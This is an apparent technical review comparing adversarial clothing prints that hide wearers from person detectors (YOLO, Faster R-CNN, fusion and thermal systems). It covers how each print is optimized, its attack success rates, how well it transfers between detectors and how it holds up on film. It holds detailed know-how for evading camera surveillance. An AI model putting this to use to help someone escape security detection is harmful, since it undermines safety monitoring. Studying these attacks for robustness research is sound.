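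As with the coat, the researchers optimize the pattern on 3D models of a body and its clothes, so every cell has its own place on the garment and the design has no repeating tile. They print an X on the fabric wherever film belongs, and a tailor sews the clothes and attaches the film.

Five volunteers wore the clothes in 116 videos, filmed from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Early-fusion detectors combine the two cameras' images, mid-fusion detectors combine features inside the network, and late-fusion detectors combine the finished predictions. The last two rows of the table are for separate detectors, one for each camera.

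| Detector | ASR, ordinary clothes | ASR, random pattern | ASR, optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Mid fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes, even against the thermal detector, so nearly all of the effect in this experiment comes from optimization. Random patterns therefore don't always work well against thermal detectors, as one did in the 2022 test. That earlier result may reflect a weakness of YOLOv3 or the size and contrast of the cold areas, and the 2022 test also measured AP instead of ASR. Both 2026 papers use a minimum IoU of 0.5, so some of the successes may be frames in which the detector found the person but placed the box badly.

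Patterns optimized against one type of system could fail against another. In digital tests, those optimized against the three fusion detectors succeeded against YOLOv11 at most 1% of the time. A pattern optimized against all the types together succeeded 96.2% of the time against YOLOv11, and between 76.4% and 99.0% of the time against four systems it had not been optimized against.

The last two rows of the table overstate how well the clothes work against a guard with two separate detectors. If an alarm sounds whenever either detector finds a person, the wearer escapes only when both fail at once. With failure rates of 61.2% and 64.4%, both fail in at most 61.2% of image pairs and possibly in as few as 25.6%. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 39%.

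## Camouflage prints fitted to the garment instead of repeated

The main alternative to a repeating texture is a print designed for one outfit, so that every spot of colour has a set place on the body. Hu, Chu and colleagues introduced it in 2023, a year after AdvTexture, and named it AdvCaT, for "adversarial camouflage texture". It covers a T-shirt and trousers and imitates digital camouflage, which is made of small rectangles in a few colours.

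They object to repeating patterns because it is hard to make them look natural. A patch that resembles a dog's head looks normal on the front of a T-shirt, they argue, but the same head all over the shirt looks weird.

The first part of this argument is weak, because most printed cloth repeats. Polka dots, tartans, small flowers and the dog prints on pyjamas are all repeating patterns. Printers commonly make cloth, including camouflage, by the metre with a rotating screen that lays down the same design at every turn. People seem to accept repetition when they are used to seeing the motif repeated.

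The second part is stronger. The same print has to work against the detector and look acceptable to people, and repetition gives the optimizer fewer patterns to choose from. Unrestricted camouflage includes repeating patterns, so on a given garment the best unrestricted print must be at least as effective as the best repeating one. How much more effective it is remains unknown, because Hu, Chu and colleagues compared AdvCaT with AdvTexture, which differs from it in colours and shapes as well as in repetition. A repeating version of AdvCaT would be a better comparison, and their method could produce one if the program measured distances across the joined edges of a tile.

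### How movable points produce camouflage

In digital camouflage, pixels of the same colour form roughly polygonal clusters. AdvCaT creates these clusters from control points scattered over the texture map, the flat image that is wrapped onto a 3D model of the clothes. Each colour has its own set of points.

The simplest rule would give every pixel the colour of its nearest control point. This divides the map into polygons, an arrangement known as a Voronoi diagram, and moving a point moves the borders around it. But a pixel would then keep its colour until a border passed over it and change abruptly when one did, so the optimizer would have no gradient to follow. Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore give each pixel a probability for every colour. If $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th control point of colour $i$, the probability of that colour at pixel $x$ is

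$$p_i(x)=\frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose a pixel is 3 units from a green point and 5 from a brown one, and all other points are too far away to matter. The probability that the pixel is green is 62% with $\alpha=4$, 88% with $\alpha=1$, and 98% with $\alpha=0.5$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the rule approaches the simple one, in which each pixel takes the color of its nearest point.

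Gumbel-softmax then turns the probabilities into single colours. A penalty pushes control points of the same colour apart, because crowded points would produce tiny polygons.

The designer chooses the palette in advance. Hu, Chu and colleagues tried several palettes, and each succeeded against Faster R-CNN in more than 97% of simulated images. Colours change on fabric, so they also printed 729 test colours on cloth, photographed them and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour will look.

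#### How far a pixel can depart from the camouflage

Standard Gumbel-softmax adds a random draw $g_i$ to the log of each colour's probability. AdvCaT lets the optimizer control part of that draw:

$$g_i=-\log\big(-\log\big((1-\lambda)\,u_i^{\text{fixed}}+\lambda\,u_i^{\text{trained}}\big)\big)$$

Both $u$ values lie between 0 and 1. The program draws the first at random and never changes it, while the optimizer can adjust the second. The setting $\lambda$ determines the weight of the adjustable part.

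The pixel that is 88% likely to be green and 12% likely to be brown turns brown only if brown's draw exceeds green's by about 2. If both fixed values are 0.5, then with $\lambda=0.3$ the optimizer can move the sum inside the logarithms between 0.35 and 0.65. Brown's draw can then exceed green's by at most 0.89, so the pixel stays green. With $\lambda=0.7$, the range is 0.15 to 0.85 and the difference can reach 2.46, which is enough to turn this pixel brown but not one that is more than 92% likely to be green. With $\lambda=1$, the difference has no limit, so the optimizer can give any pixel any colour regardless of the control points.

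A higher $\lambda$ made the attack stronger but the print less like camouflage, and at $\lambda=1$ the print looked "somehow strange". Hu, Chu and colleagues chose 0.7 as a compromise. Making the print look like camouflage therefore weakens the attack somewhat, even when the pattern doesn't have to repeat.

### Moving the print across the seams

The optimization uses a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. The texture map shows the flattened pieces of cloth in the shapes a tailor will cut, so it can go straight to the printer. At every step, the program renders the figure, pastes it onto one of 376 background photographs and runs the detector. It then adjusts the print to lower the confidence of the "person" box that best fits the figure. To improve the print where it works worst, the program more often picks viewing angles at which the detector's confidence is still high. AdvTexture's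 optimization could not do this because it had no 3D body model to rotate.

Real cloth stretches and slips, and the program has to imitate this by moving the print over the body. Warping the texture map directly does not work because edges that meet on the body can be far apart on the map. The left edge of the shirt's front and the edge of the back that it meets have other pieces and empty background between them on the map. Even a mild warp put background colour on the front of the shirt and colours from the back on the sleeves.

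Hu, Chu and colleagues solved this with a second map, on which pieces that meet on the body are also neighbours. They made it by "zipping" the pieces together. Forces pull matching edge points towards each other, while every small triangle of cloth resists a change of shape like a spring. The second map distorts sizes too much for printing, so the program uses both maps to find the colour of each visible point:

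1. It locates the point on the printable map.
2. It finds the same point on the zipped map.
3. It shifts the point there with a TPS warp.
4. It checks which triangle of cloth the shifted point lies in.
5. It reads the colour at that position from the printable map.

A point near the side seam may therefore take its colour from the back of the shirt, as if the print had slid around the body. The program also bends the whole figure with a 3D thin plate spline (TPS).

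In simulation, a print optimized without warping lost much of its effect as the test figure became more distorted. Bending the figure during optimization helped, but the print still weakened considerably under the largest distortions. With the zipped map, the success rate stayed high even under those distortions, and adding bending improved it only slightly. The results were consistent on a second body model that was not used in the optimization.

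### How natural the T-shirts looked to 93 people

To test how natural AdvCaT looks, Hu, Chu and colleagues showed eight pictures of T-shirts to 93 people aged 18 to 57. All the pictures used the same virtual garment and appeared on one page in random order. The participants rated each from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural"). The table gives the reported scores.

| Print on the T-shirt | Average score | Standard deviation |
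|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print | 6.08 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 | 1.39 |
| AdvCaT | 4.89 | 1.39 |
| NatPatch | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| T-shirt pattern of 2020 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| AdvTexture for YOLO | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| AdvTexture for Faster R-CNN | 1.69 | 0.95 |

AdvCaT's lead over the five older adversarial patterns is far too large to be chance. Its average rating was also close to that of ordinary camouflage, and the gap of 0.16 could easily be chance. With 93 ratings and a standard deviation of 1.39, each average has a standard error of about 0.14. The standard error of the gap is about 0.20 if the ratings are independent, so a true gap of half a point would also fit the data.

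AdvTexture had the lowest scores, but this is weak evidence against repetition because its optimization rewarded smoothness and attack strength, not resemblance to ordinary cloth. NatPatch is more relevant because its designers tried to make it look natural, yet it scored only 2.54. Hu, Chu and colleagues tiled the older patches in their comparisons, and if they also did so for the survey pictures, NatPatch's low score supports their point about the dog's head. The survey included no print designed both to repeat and to look ordinary.

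The survey participants judged pictures of T-shirts, one per print, and the survey did not measure whether the clothes would attract attention. AdvCaT may also have benefited from appearing beside much stranger patterns. The outfit that the researchers filmed had matching trousers, and somebody in camouflage from neck to ankle may look natural but still stand out in an office lobby.

### The clothes on film

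Hu, Chu and colleagues had three outfits made, one with random camouflage and two with AdvCaT prints. They had optimized one of the AdvCaT prints with the cloth warping and the other without it. Three actors turned slowly three metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per outfit. The team ran Faster R-CNN on the frames, with the stricter IoU limit of 0.1.

| Print | ASR | Successful frames out of 192 |
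|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0.00% | 0 |
| AdvCaT, optimized without warping | 19.27% | 37 |
| AdvCaT, optimized with warping | 85.94% | 165 |

Faster R-CNN detected the wearer of random camouflage in every frame, so the attack depends entirely on optimization. A print fitted to a rigid 3D figure works poorly on a real person, as the difference between the two AdvCaT outfits shows. Even with warping, the attack success rate fell from 99.36% in simulation to 85.94% on film, where it was similar indoors (86.46%) and outdoors (85.42%).

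Zhang and colleagues later used the same 3D method without the camouflage, optimizing the colour of every pixel freely, and their clothes reached 96% on film against Faster R-CNN. The ten-point difference shows only roughly how much the camouflage look reduces effectiveness, because they filmed different people and used the more lenient IoU limit of 0.5.

A fitted print may still fail if the camera uses a different detector from the one the print was designed for. In simulation, the AdvCaT print for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 92% of images against Mask R-CNN, a closely related model, but in 28% against YOLOv3 and 18% against YOLOv2. The print for YOLOv3 succeeded in at most 27% of images against each of five other detectors. AdvTexture's shirts for the R-CNN models also worked well across that family but poorly against YOLOv3, so this weakness is not specific to either design.

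### Every printed piece has a set place

Hu, Chu and colleagues printed the pieces of the texture map separately, and the tailor had to sew each one in its position on the 3D model. A skirt would need a new 3D model and a new optimization. AdvTexture can cover clothes of any shape, as Hu and colleagues showed with T-shirts, skirts and dresses. A manufacturer could print AdvTexture by the metre and cut every size from the same roll, while a fitted print has to be enlarged or redesigned for each size.

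The print also moves when someone wears the clothes. A shirt rides up when its wearer reaches for something and hangs differently on a broad chest than on a narrow one. The three actors who tested AdvCaT were between 175 and 178 cm tall, so the filmed test hardly covers differences in build.

Zhang and colleagues measured how sensitive fitted prints are to such errors and found a partial remedy, which they call position jittering. They enlarge the texture map by a fraction $\gamma$ in both directions. At every optimization step, the program cuts a map of the original size from a random position in the larger one and puts it on the 3D figure. The finished print is cut from the centre. If the original map is 1,000 pixels wide and $\gamma=0.1$, the larger map is 1,100 pixels wide, and the print shifts by up to 50 pixels to either side during optimization, which would be 7.5 cm if the original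 map represents 1.5 metres of cloth.

Zhang and colleagues then tested finished prints at shifted positions on Faster R-CNN. The shifts weakened the attack, most of all for prints optimized without jittering, while prints optimized with larger shifts withstood misplacement better. They chose $\gamma=0.1$ for their clothes. The test moves the whole map at once, whereas a tailor's errors move each piece separately. A sleeve may sit too high while the front is slightly off to one side, and prints optimized with jittering might tolerate such combinations less well.

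Jittering is a limited form of the random cutting behind AdvTexture. Toroidal cropping lets a cut start anywhere in the tile, while jittering with $\gamma=0.1$ keeps the print within 5% of its intended position. As $\gamma$ grows, each part of the print has to work in more places on the body, and the print becomes more like cloth that a tailor can cut anywhere.

A print that doesn't repeat can also tolerate cutting, as EGA, the version of AdvTexture without a repeating tile, did in the random-cut test. AdvCaT's disadvantage in tailoring therefore comes from fitting the print to the body, and other non-repeating prints need not have it.

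### Prints for moving people, high cameras and drones

AdvCaT's 3D figure had a fixed pose, but real people sit, bend and raise their arms. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) replaced the figure with a neural network that learns a person's shape from video and can render that person in new poses. The image generator Stable Diffusion produces the pattern. The optimizer adjusts the random numbers the generator starts from, as TC-EGA does with its own generator, and tests the result on many poses, camera angles and backgrounds.

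UV-Attack departs only partly from repetition, because Li and colleagues still repeat the generated patch over the body, citing AdvTexture's robustness as justification. In simulated images of varied poses, with an IoU threshold of 0.1, their pattern succeeded against an R-CNN detector in 85.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% for AdvCaT and 6.75% for AdvTexture. AdvCaT scored 97.2% when the pose was fixed, so varying the pose removed most of its effect. However, Li and colleagues trained the rival patterns on a single pose and their own on many.

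They also varied how much of the body the pattern covered. The pattern succeeded against the R-CNN detector in 23% of cases when it covered only the upper body, 47% with the arms added, and 84% with the arms and thighs added. Repeating the patch made this easy to test because the same design could cover any part of the body.

#### A walking person seen from above

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) kept AdvCaT's control points but started from photographs of clothes in online shops. They reduced each garment to six colours and 600 control points per colour, then used an optimizer to move the points. The clothes should therefore still look broadly like ones people already buy, though the researchers did not ask anyone to rate them.

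The print covers a shirt, trousers and a hat. During optimization, a figure wearing them walks while a cloth simulator makes the clothes swing and fold. Frames in which the detector is more confident get more weight. If a video had only two frames, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would get 83% of the weight. This weighting suits surveillance, where detection in a single frame can be enough to reveal the wearer.

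The camera looked down at 40 to 70 degrees, much more steeply than in the tests of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Against YOLOv3, the print succeeded in an average of 94.7% of the frames in each simulated video, compared with 80.7% for AdvTexture and 40.8% for AdvCaT. In filmed clips, the print's average was 86.2%, but the detector failed from start to finish in only 39.6% of them.

Much of the lead over AdvTexture may come from the hat. Without it, the simulated success rate fell from 94.7% to 70.9%, below AdvTexture's 80.7%. Zhou and colleagues tested the rival methods in their original settings, which did not include hats. Adding a hat cut from AdvTexture cloth would make the comparison fairer and require no new optimization.

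#### Colours that match the surroundings

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothes to hide people from both drones and human observers. They penalise their image generator if its colours stray from military palettes such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. A second penalty keeps the local contrast near a chosen level, so the print is neither flat nor too busy.

VFACamou succeeded in 93.0% of simulated images against Faster R-CNN, with varied poses and an IoU limit of 0.1, compared with 12.1% for AdvTexture and 3.6% for AdvCaT. AdvTexture's figure rises to 62.2% at an IoU limit of 0.5, so the detector drew a confident but badly fitting box in half of the images.

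Yan and colleagues measured naturalness by how closely the print's colours matched the background. The penalties raised this similarity from 64.2% to 75.3%. This measures concealment more than ordinary appearance, since a print that matches tree trunks may be hard to see in a wood but very noticeable in a shopping street. A colour-similarity formula therefore cannot replace a survey like the one for AdvCaT.

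### AdvCaT and AdvTexture in the same tests

These studies and the original AdvCaT experiments allow several direct comparisons between a fitted print and a repeating one. All figures below come from simulations with an IoU limit of 0.1.

| Test | Detector | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Chu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Li and colleagues, fixed pose | R-CNN | 22.5% | 97.2% |
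| Li and colleagues, varied poses | R-CNN | 6.75% | 25.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, varied poses | Faster R-CNN | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| Li and colleagues, fixed pose | YOLOv3 | 45.9% | 93.2% |
| Li and colleagues, varied poses | YOLOv3 | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| Yan and colleagues, varied poses | YOLOv8 | 26.6% | 11.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, walking | YOLOv3 | 80.7% | 40.8% |

AdvCaT is clearly better against the R-CNN models if the figure keeps a fixed pose. With varied poses both prints do badly, and AdvCaT's 3.6% is barely above the 1% that random camouflage achieved in the AdvCaT creators' own simulation. A fitted print may lose more of its effect than a repeating one when transferred to another body model, because its colours can end up in the wrong places. However, Hu, Chu and colleagues saw no such large drop on their own second body model.

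Rival methods also tend to score lower when other researchers test them. In tests of varied poses using the same data set of people, UV-Attack scored 85.8% when its creators ran it but only 43.3% when Yan and colleagues did. The low scores of AdvTexture and AdvCaT may therefore partly reflect how the later studies adapted them.

Results against YOLO models conflict. AdvCaT did better in both of Li and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, but AdvTexture succeeded roughly twice as often as AdvCaT in the tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues. AdvTexture also did better on the rendered outfit that Wang and colleagues tested with YOLOv5. Badly placed boxes account for most of AdvTexture's success against Faster R-CNN in Hu, Chu and colleagues' simulation. They don't account for its score against YOLOv3 in Zhou and colleagues' test, which was still 76.9% at an IoU limit of 0.01.

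## AdvTiles, a camouflage print assembled from many learned tiles

AdvTexture covers a garment with copies of one tile, while every spot of an AdvCaT print has its own place on the body. AdvTiles, published by Wang and colleagues in August 2026, lies between the two. It learns 76 camouflage tiles, each 64 by 64 pixels, and which tile to put in each cell of a grid laid over the texture map of a shirt and trousers. A tile can appear many times, but the arrangement doesn't have to repeat.

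Wang and colleagues wanted finer control than AdvCaT offers. A limited set of control points determines AdvCaT's regions of colour, so the optimizer can't easily refine a single detail inside a region. AdvTiles gives the optimizer separate tiles to adjust.

### Edge labels and a layout of four tiles

Camouflage assembled from arbitrary squares would look like patchwork, with colours stopping abruptly at the edge of each square. Every tile therefore has four labels, one for each edge, and edges that touch should have the same label. If tile $j$ is to the right of tile $i$, the first condition below applies, and if it is underneath, the second does:

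$$k_i^{\text{right}}=k_j^{\text{left}},\qquad k_i^{\text{bottom}}=k_j^{\text{top}}$$

Mathematicians call such squares Wang tiles, after Hao Wang, who proposed them in 1961. He conjectured that any finite set of tiles that can cover an infinite plane can also cover it in a repeating pattern. His student Robert Berger disproved this in 1966 with a set of 20,426 tiles that can cover the plane only without repeating, and the smallest such set has 11. Camouflage doesn't need tiles that prevent repetition. AdvTiles uses the same edge rule as programmers do in computer graphics, to join a small stock of tiles in many different orders.

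Suppose there are two labels, 1 and 2, and three tiles:

| Tile | Left | Right | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A 2 by 2 grid can start with A in the top left cell. B fits to the right of A because their touching edges are both labeled 1, and another B fits below A because those edges are both labeled 2. The last cell needs a tile with a 2 on its left edge and a 1 on its top edge, so either A or C fits.

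AdvTiles permits either A or C in the last cell. With A, the block can repeat forever because its right side matches its left and its bottom matches its top. With C, the four tiles still join correctly, but a second copy of the block doesn't fit beside the first because C has a 2 on its right and the B that would come next has a 1 on its left.

Edge labels don't constrain diagonal neighbours, which touch only at a point. *Content-aware Tile Generation using Exterior Boundary Inpainting* (2024) calls the result the corner problem: every corner of every tile has to match, which makes the repetition noticeable. On clothes, this could put the same small spot of colour at every crossing of the grid, though the irregular shapes of camouflage might hide it.

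### Four properties of a tile and one choice per cell

The designer fixes the palette in advance. Within a tile, the optimizer can then change four properties:

- where the colour regions lie, by shifting them horizontally and vertically
- how sharp the transition between two regions is
- how wavy their borders are
- how much of the tile each region covers

A tile has five adjustable numbers if the shift needs two and each other property needs one. A tile of the same size with freely chosen pixels would have 12,288. Limiting the tile to five numbers should keep the print looking like camouflage, but it excludes most of the patterns that an unrestricted attack could use.

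For each grid cell, the program keeps a score for each of the 76 tiles. It chooses a tile with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, so the rendered clothes always show one complete tile per cell.

The formula implies that only tiles in the current layout get a gradient for their shape. A tile left out of the layout doesn't improve until a random draw brings it back. A tile that appears in ten cells has to suit all ten, because any change to it shows up in every copy. AdvTiles therefore keeps some repetition even when the layout has no period.

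### Balancing the attack against the look of the print

At every step, the program wraps the print around a human figure made by 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged blobs. It varies the viewpoint, size, lighting and street background, as in the rendered test images. It then adjusts the tiles and the layout to reduce a weighted sum of four losses:

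$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{seam}}$$

The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's confidence in the "person" box that best fits the figure.

The edge loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}$ penalises mismatched edges without forbidding them. It is 1 minus the average probability that neighbouring tiles match. Suppose the first three cells of the small layout are fixed, and the last will be A with probability 0.5, C with 0.3 and B with 0.2. B fits neither neighbour, so the last cell's two joins each match with probability 0.8, while the other two joins match with certainty. The average is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1.

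The diversity loss discourages the program from relying on a few tiles. If $u_i$ is the share of cells that use tile $i$, and $N$ is the number of tiles available, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{-\sum_i u_i\ln u_i}{\ln N}$$

With A in the last cell, A and B each fill half the grid and the loss is 0.37. With C in that cell instead, A, B and C fill 25%, 50% and 25% of the grid, and the loss falls to 0.05. The difference after weighting is 0.16, so on a single image the program would choose the repeatable layout, the one with A, only if it lowered the detector's confidence by 0.16 more than the other layout did. The loss therefore discourages short periods, but a long period that used all 76 tiles equally would not be penalized.

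The seam loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{seam}}$ is the average colour difference between adjacent pixels on either side of a tile boundary. Matching labels don't guarantee matching colours, because each tile can shift and resize its own regions.

Wang and colleagues vary the size and number of their tiles, but they don't report results without the edge or seam loss, so it is unclear how much smooth joins help the attack. *AdvSerial* smooths the joins of a repeated pattern differently. It overlaps neighbouring copies and cuts them along the path where they differ least, avoiding places where the detector is sensitive. Adding this step to a basic version of the attack raised its ASR from 82.8% to 84.6%, a small gain that might matter less to the wearer than having a less conspicuous print.

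### A layout fitted to one outfit

The finished AdvTiles layout is made for a particular shirt and pair of trousers, and it may not work if the cloth is cut differently. The program tests the whole outfit on the figure, whereas Hu and colleagues optimized AdvTexture on pieces that could start anywhere in the tile. A tailor has to put each printed piece of AdvTiles in its intended place. The edge rule covers only neighbouring cells of the grid, so pieces that are sewn together may not match, and the print can break at a shoulder or side seam.

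A manufacturer could try arranging the 76 tiles in a periodic sheet and selling it by the metre. The edge labels would help keep the joins neat, but the attack might depend on the learned arrangement. Shuffling the finished layout within the edge rules and measuring the ASR again would show how much the attack depends on the arrangement.

### Level with the repeated patches on YOLOv5

AdvTiles succeeded against YOLOv5 in 97.5% of the 1,216 rendered test images, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT. Patches repeated over the outfit did almost as well, with AdvTexture at 96.9% and the pattern from *AdvReal* (2025), which shares two authors with AdvTiles, at 97.2%. Those gaps are about seven and four images, and the reported variation in the scores could account for both.

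Wang and colleagues add that AdvTiles mainly suppresses detections, while the repeated AdvReal pattern also causes false ones. Their recall and precision figures imply that a detector would draw about 3 correct and 8 wrong boxes per 100 wearers of AdvTiles, compared with 33 boxes for AdvReal. Repeated AdvTexture leaves about 3 correct and 2 wrong boxes, so a guard would have even less to notice. The count for AdvTiles is rough because its precision varied widely (24.8%, plus or minus 10.9 points).

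These results show that a print restricted to camouflage colours and shapes can match conspicuous, unrestricted patterns, at least in a test where several methods come close to 100%. They don't show that many learned tiles attack better than one repeated tile.

### Distance and viewing angle

Wang and colleagues also break the ASR down by distance and by horizontal and vertical camera angle. The last column of the table below is the AdvTiles score minus the score of the unoptimized random camouflage, a rough measure of what the optimization adds.

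| View | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage | AdvTiles minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 40.8% | 24.0% | 70.4 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 33.5% | 30.1% | 41.7 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 28.6 |
| Horizontal 0° | 98.3% | 49.0% | 24.0% | 74.3 |
| Horizontal 45° | 97.3% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 83.2 |
| Horizontal 90° | 96.1% | 77.0% | 49.3% | 46.8 |
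| Horizontal 135° | 95.2% | 37.2% | 29.5% | 65.7 |
| Horizontal 180° | 99.7% | 44.9% | 37.6% | 62.1 |
| Horizontal 270° | 98.6% | 66.5% | 48.4% | 50.2 |
| Vertical 5° | 98.8% | 47.0% | 24.3% | 74.5 |
| Vertical 15° | 98.1% | 20.5% | 22.7% | 75.4 |
| Vertical 25° | 93.8% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 76.0 |
| Vertical 30° | 88.9% | 15.1% | 16.4% | 72.5 |

Distance weakens AdvTiles more than its ASR alone indicates. Its ASR falls by 35 points between 3 and 9 metres, but its advantage over random camouflage shrinks by 50 points, because the detector also gets worse at finding the figure in random camouflage. At 9 metres, the figure is a third as tall as at 3 metres, and each tile covers a ninth as many pixels. Most of the drop comes after 6 metres, perhaps because few training images showed such a small figure.

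The print's advantage over the control hardly changes as the camera rises from 5 to 30 degrees. The print's ASR drops from 98.8% to 88.9%, but the control's ASR drops too, because the detector finds this figure more easily from the higher angle. The test did not cover steeper angles, which surveillance cameras can have.

From every horizontal angle, AdvTiles stays above 95%. In the two side views, however, random camouflage already succeeds in nearly half the images.

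#### The rivals in this comparison

AdvTiles has the best score in every column of the original table, but the patch-based patterns it is compared with appear to be the unrepeated versions. Wang and colleagues add "-T" to the names of repeated patterns elsewhere in the paper, but not in this table. AdvTexture's scores of 30.4% to 54.1% also suggest this, since they are close to its overall 39.1% as an unrepeated patch and far below its 96.9% when repeated. The table therefore mostly compares a full outfit with patches that cover a small part of one, so it can't show whether AdvTiles withstands distance or awkward angles better than repeated AdvTexture does.

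Yan and colleagues instead tiled the competing patch-based attacks over the clothes in their own tests "for fairness". Tiling removes the difference in coverage, but it doesn't always make an attack strong. The tiled 2019 patch succeeded in only 2.7% of images against Faster R-CNN.

Zhou and colleagues tested AdvTexture from much higher cameras than Wang and colleagues did. AdvTexture's success rate rose from 67.1% at 40 degrees to 91.7% at 70 degrees, while AdvCaT's rose from 21.0% to 58.2%. All the rival methods did better from the steepest angle, so people are probably harder to detect from that angle whatever they wear. Still, the result at 40 degrees suggests that a full outfit of AdvTexture would have been a stronger baseline than the unrepeated patch, which reached only 30.4% at 30 degrees.

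AdvCaT is the only optimized rival in this table that seems to cover the whole outfit, but the results may understate how well it works too. It did worse than random camouflage at three of the four vertical angles. The change of 3D figure may have weakened it, or the print may have been made for another detector.

### Tile size, tile number and three scores for the same settings

Tiles of 64 by 64 pixels gave the highest ASR of the sizes tested, about 93.8%. In a separate test of how many tiles to use, 76 gave the best result, about 91.5%, and adding more only lengthened training. The extra options probably made the search harder, as with the finer grids of insulated squares.

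With its default settings, AdvTiles scores 93.8% and 91.5% in the two tests and 97.5% in the main comparison. The tests may have used shorter training or different images. The 6-point spread between these scores is ten times AdvTiles' lead over repeated AdvTexture.

At the default size, training took 71.5 seconds per epoch, so the full 800 epochs would take about 16 hours.

### Transfer between ten detectors

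Wang and colleagues optimized prints for different detectors and tested them on ten. They report an average attack success rate of 86.2% over several detectors. A print made for YOLOv8 succeeded in 75.8% of images against YOLOv5, 63.2% against YOLO26 and 97.2% against FCOS, a detector that works in a single pass without preset box shapes.

Wang and colleagues report a score for random camouflage only against YOLOv5, so the print's apparently almost perfect transfer to FCOS is uncertain. If FCOS often misses the rendered figure in ordinary clothes, part of the 97.2% is not due to the print. The 63.2% against YOLO26, a detector released in 2026, is also encouraging for the wearer but needs the same control.

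### The clothes on film and the claim to look natural

Wang and colleagues had the print made into real clothes and filmed them next to AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. AdvTiles had an attack success rate above 90% at most angles around the body. AdvCaT's success varied greatly with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

AdvTiles seems to cope with real folds even though the 3D figure used to optimize it keeps a fixed shape. An AdvCaT print optimized on a figure whose cloth didn't warp succeeded in only 19% of filmed frames. The AdvTiles result therefore gives some support to the idea that separate tiles tolerate deformation. But the main paper doesn't report how many people or frames the filmed scores are based on, and its caption contradicts its text about which person in the comparison photographs is wearing AdvTiles and which is wearing AdvCaT.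 The filmed comparison didn't include clothes printed with repeated AdvTexture.

The only evidence that AdvTiles looks natural is pictures. Wang and colleagues report no ratings by people, whereas 93 participants had judged AdvCaT nearly as natural as ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles could plausibly do about as well, because its palette is limited and its tiles' edges match. An easy way to find out would be to add AdvTiles to the same survey, along with a close-up in which people could notice the grid.

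### When something covers part of the clothes

Wang and colleagues argue that a print optimized as a whole depends on the whole pattern being visible, so it works less well when part of it is hidden. They argue that tiles with their own parameters should preserve local features that still affect the detector. They don't test this. They vary distance, angle, light and weather, but never put a car, a bag or another person in front of the wearer.

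The AdvTiles method doesn't guarantee that the print will work when part of the outfit is hidden. The detection loss is computed on the complete outfit, so the optimization doesn't require a sleeve to be effective without the chest. A tile could be useless by itself and still lower the loss in combination with its neighbours. There is more reason to expect robustness from the infrared cloth of 2022, because its optimization used pieces as small as a quarter of the tile. Testing AdvTiles would be easy, since the program already pastes the figure onto street scenes and could also paste a parked car over its legs.

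In *AdvOcl*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2024) had already studied naturalistic clothing patterns under occlusion. They generated patterns for everyday clothes with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Wang and colleagues note that the evaluation was mainly digital and that the patterns are difficult to use in the physical world, so *AdvOcl* provides little evidence of how well printed clothes work behind a real obstacle.

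In July 2026, *AdvSerial* tested a related problem, in which the wearer's own limbs hide the cloth. It compared several patterns in ten videos, half indoors and half outdoors, of people standing, turning and moving. The table shows how often the detector still found the person, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The detector found people in ordinary clothes every time.

| Movement | NatPatch | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
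|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 75.4% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Turning | 79.2% | 21.7% | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| Sneaking | 72.9% | 16.8% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Running | 82.5% | 48.9% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| Walking | 85.3% | 53.3% | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| Swinging the arms | 88.7% | 61.3% | 52.2% | 29.3% |

AdvTexture hides a person who stands still as well as any other pattern, but the detector finds the wearer in over half the frames when they walk or swing their arms. A texture can therefore fail on a moving body even if it works wherever the cloth is cut. The AdvSerial pattern hides moving wearers better, probably in part because its optimization included figures in motion.

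*AdvSerial* attributes the failures to limbs covering the pattern and to a moving body showing more of the features a detector uses to recognize people. The second explanation may matter more. Running moves the arms and legs at least as much as walking, yet the detector found runners in the AdvSerial pattern less than half as often as walkers. If covered cloth were the main problem, the detector should have found runners about as often as walkers. Filming a person standing still behind a low wall would separate the two effects.

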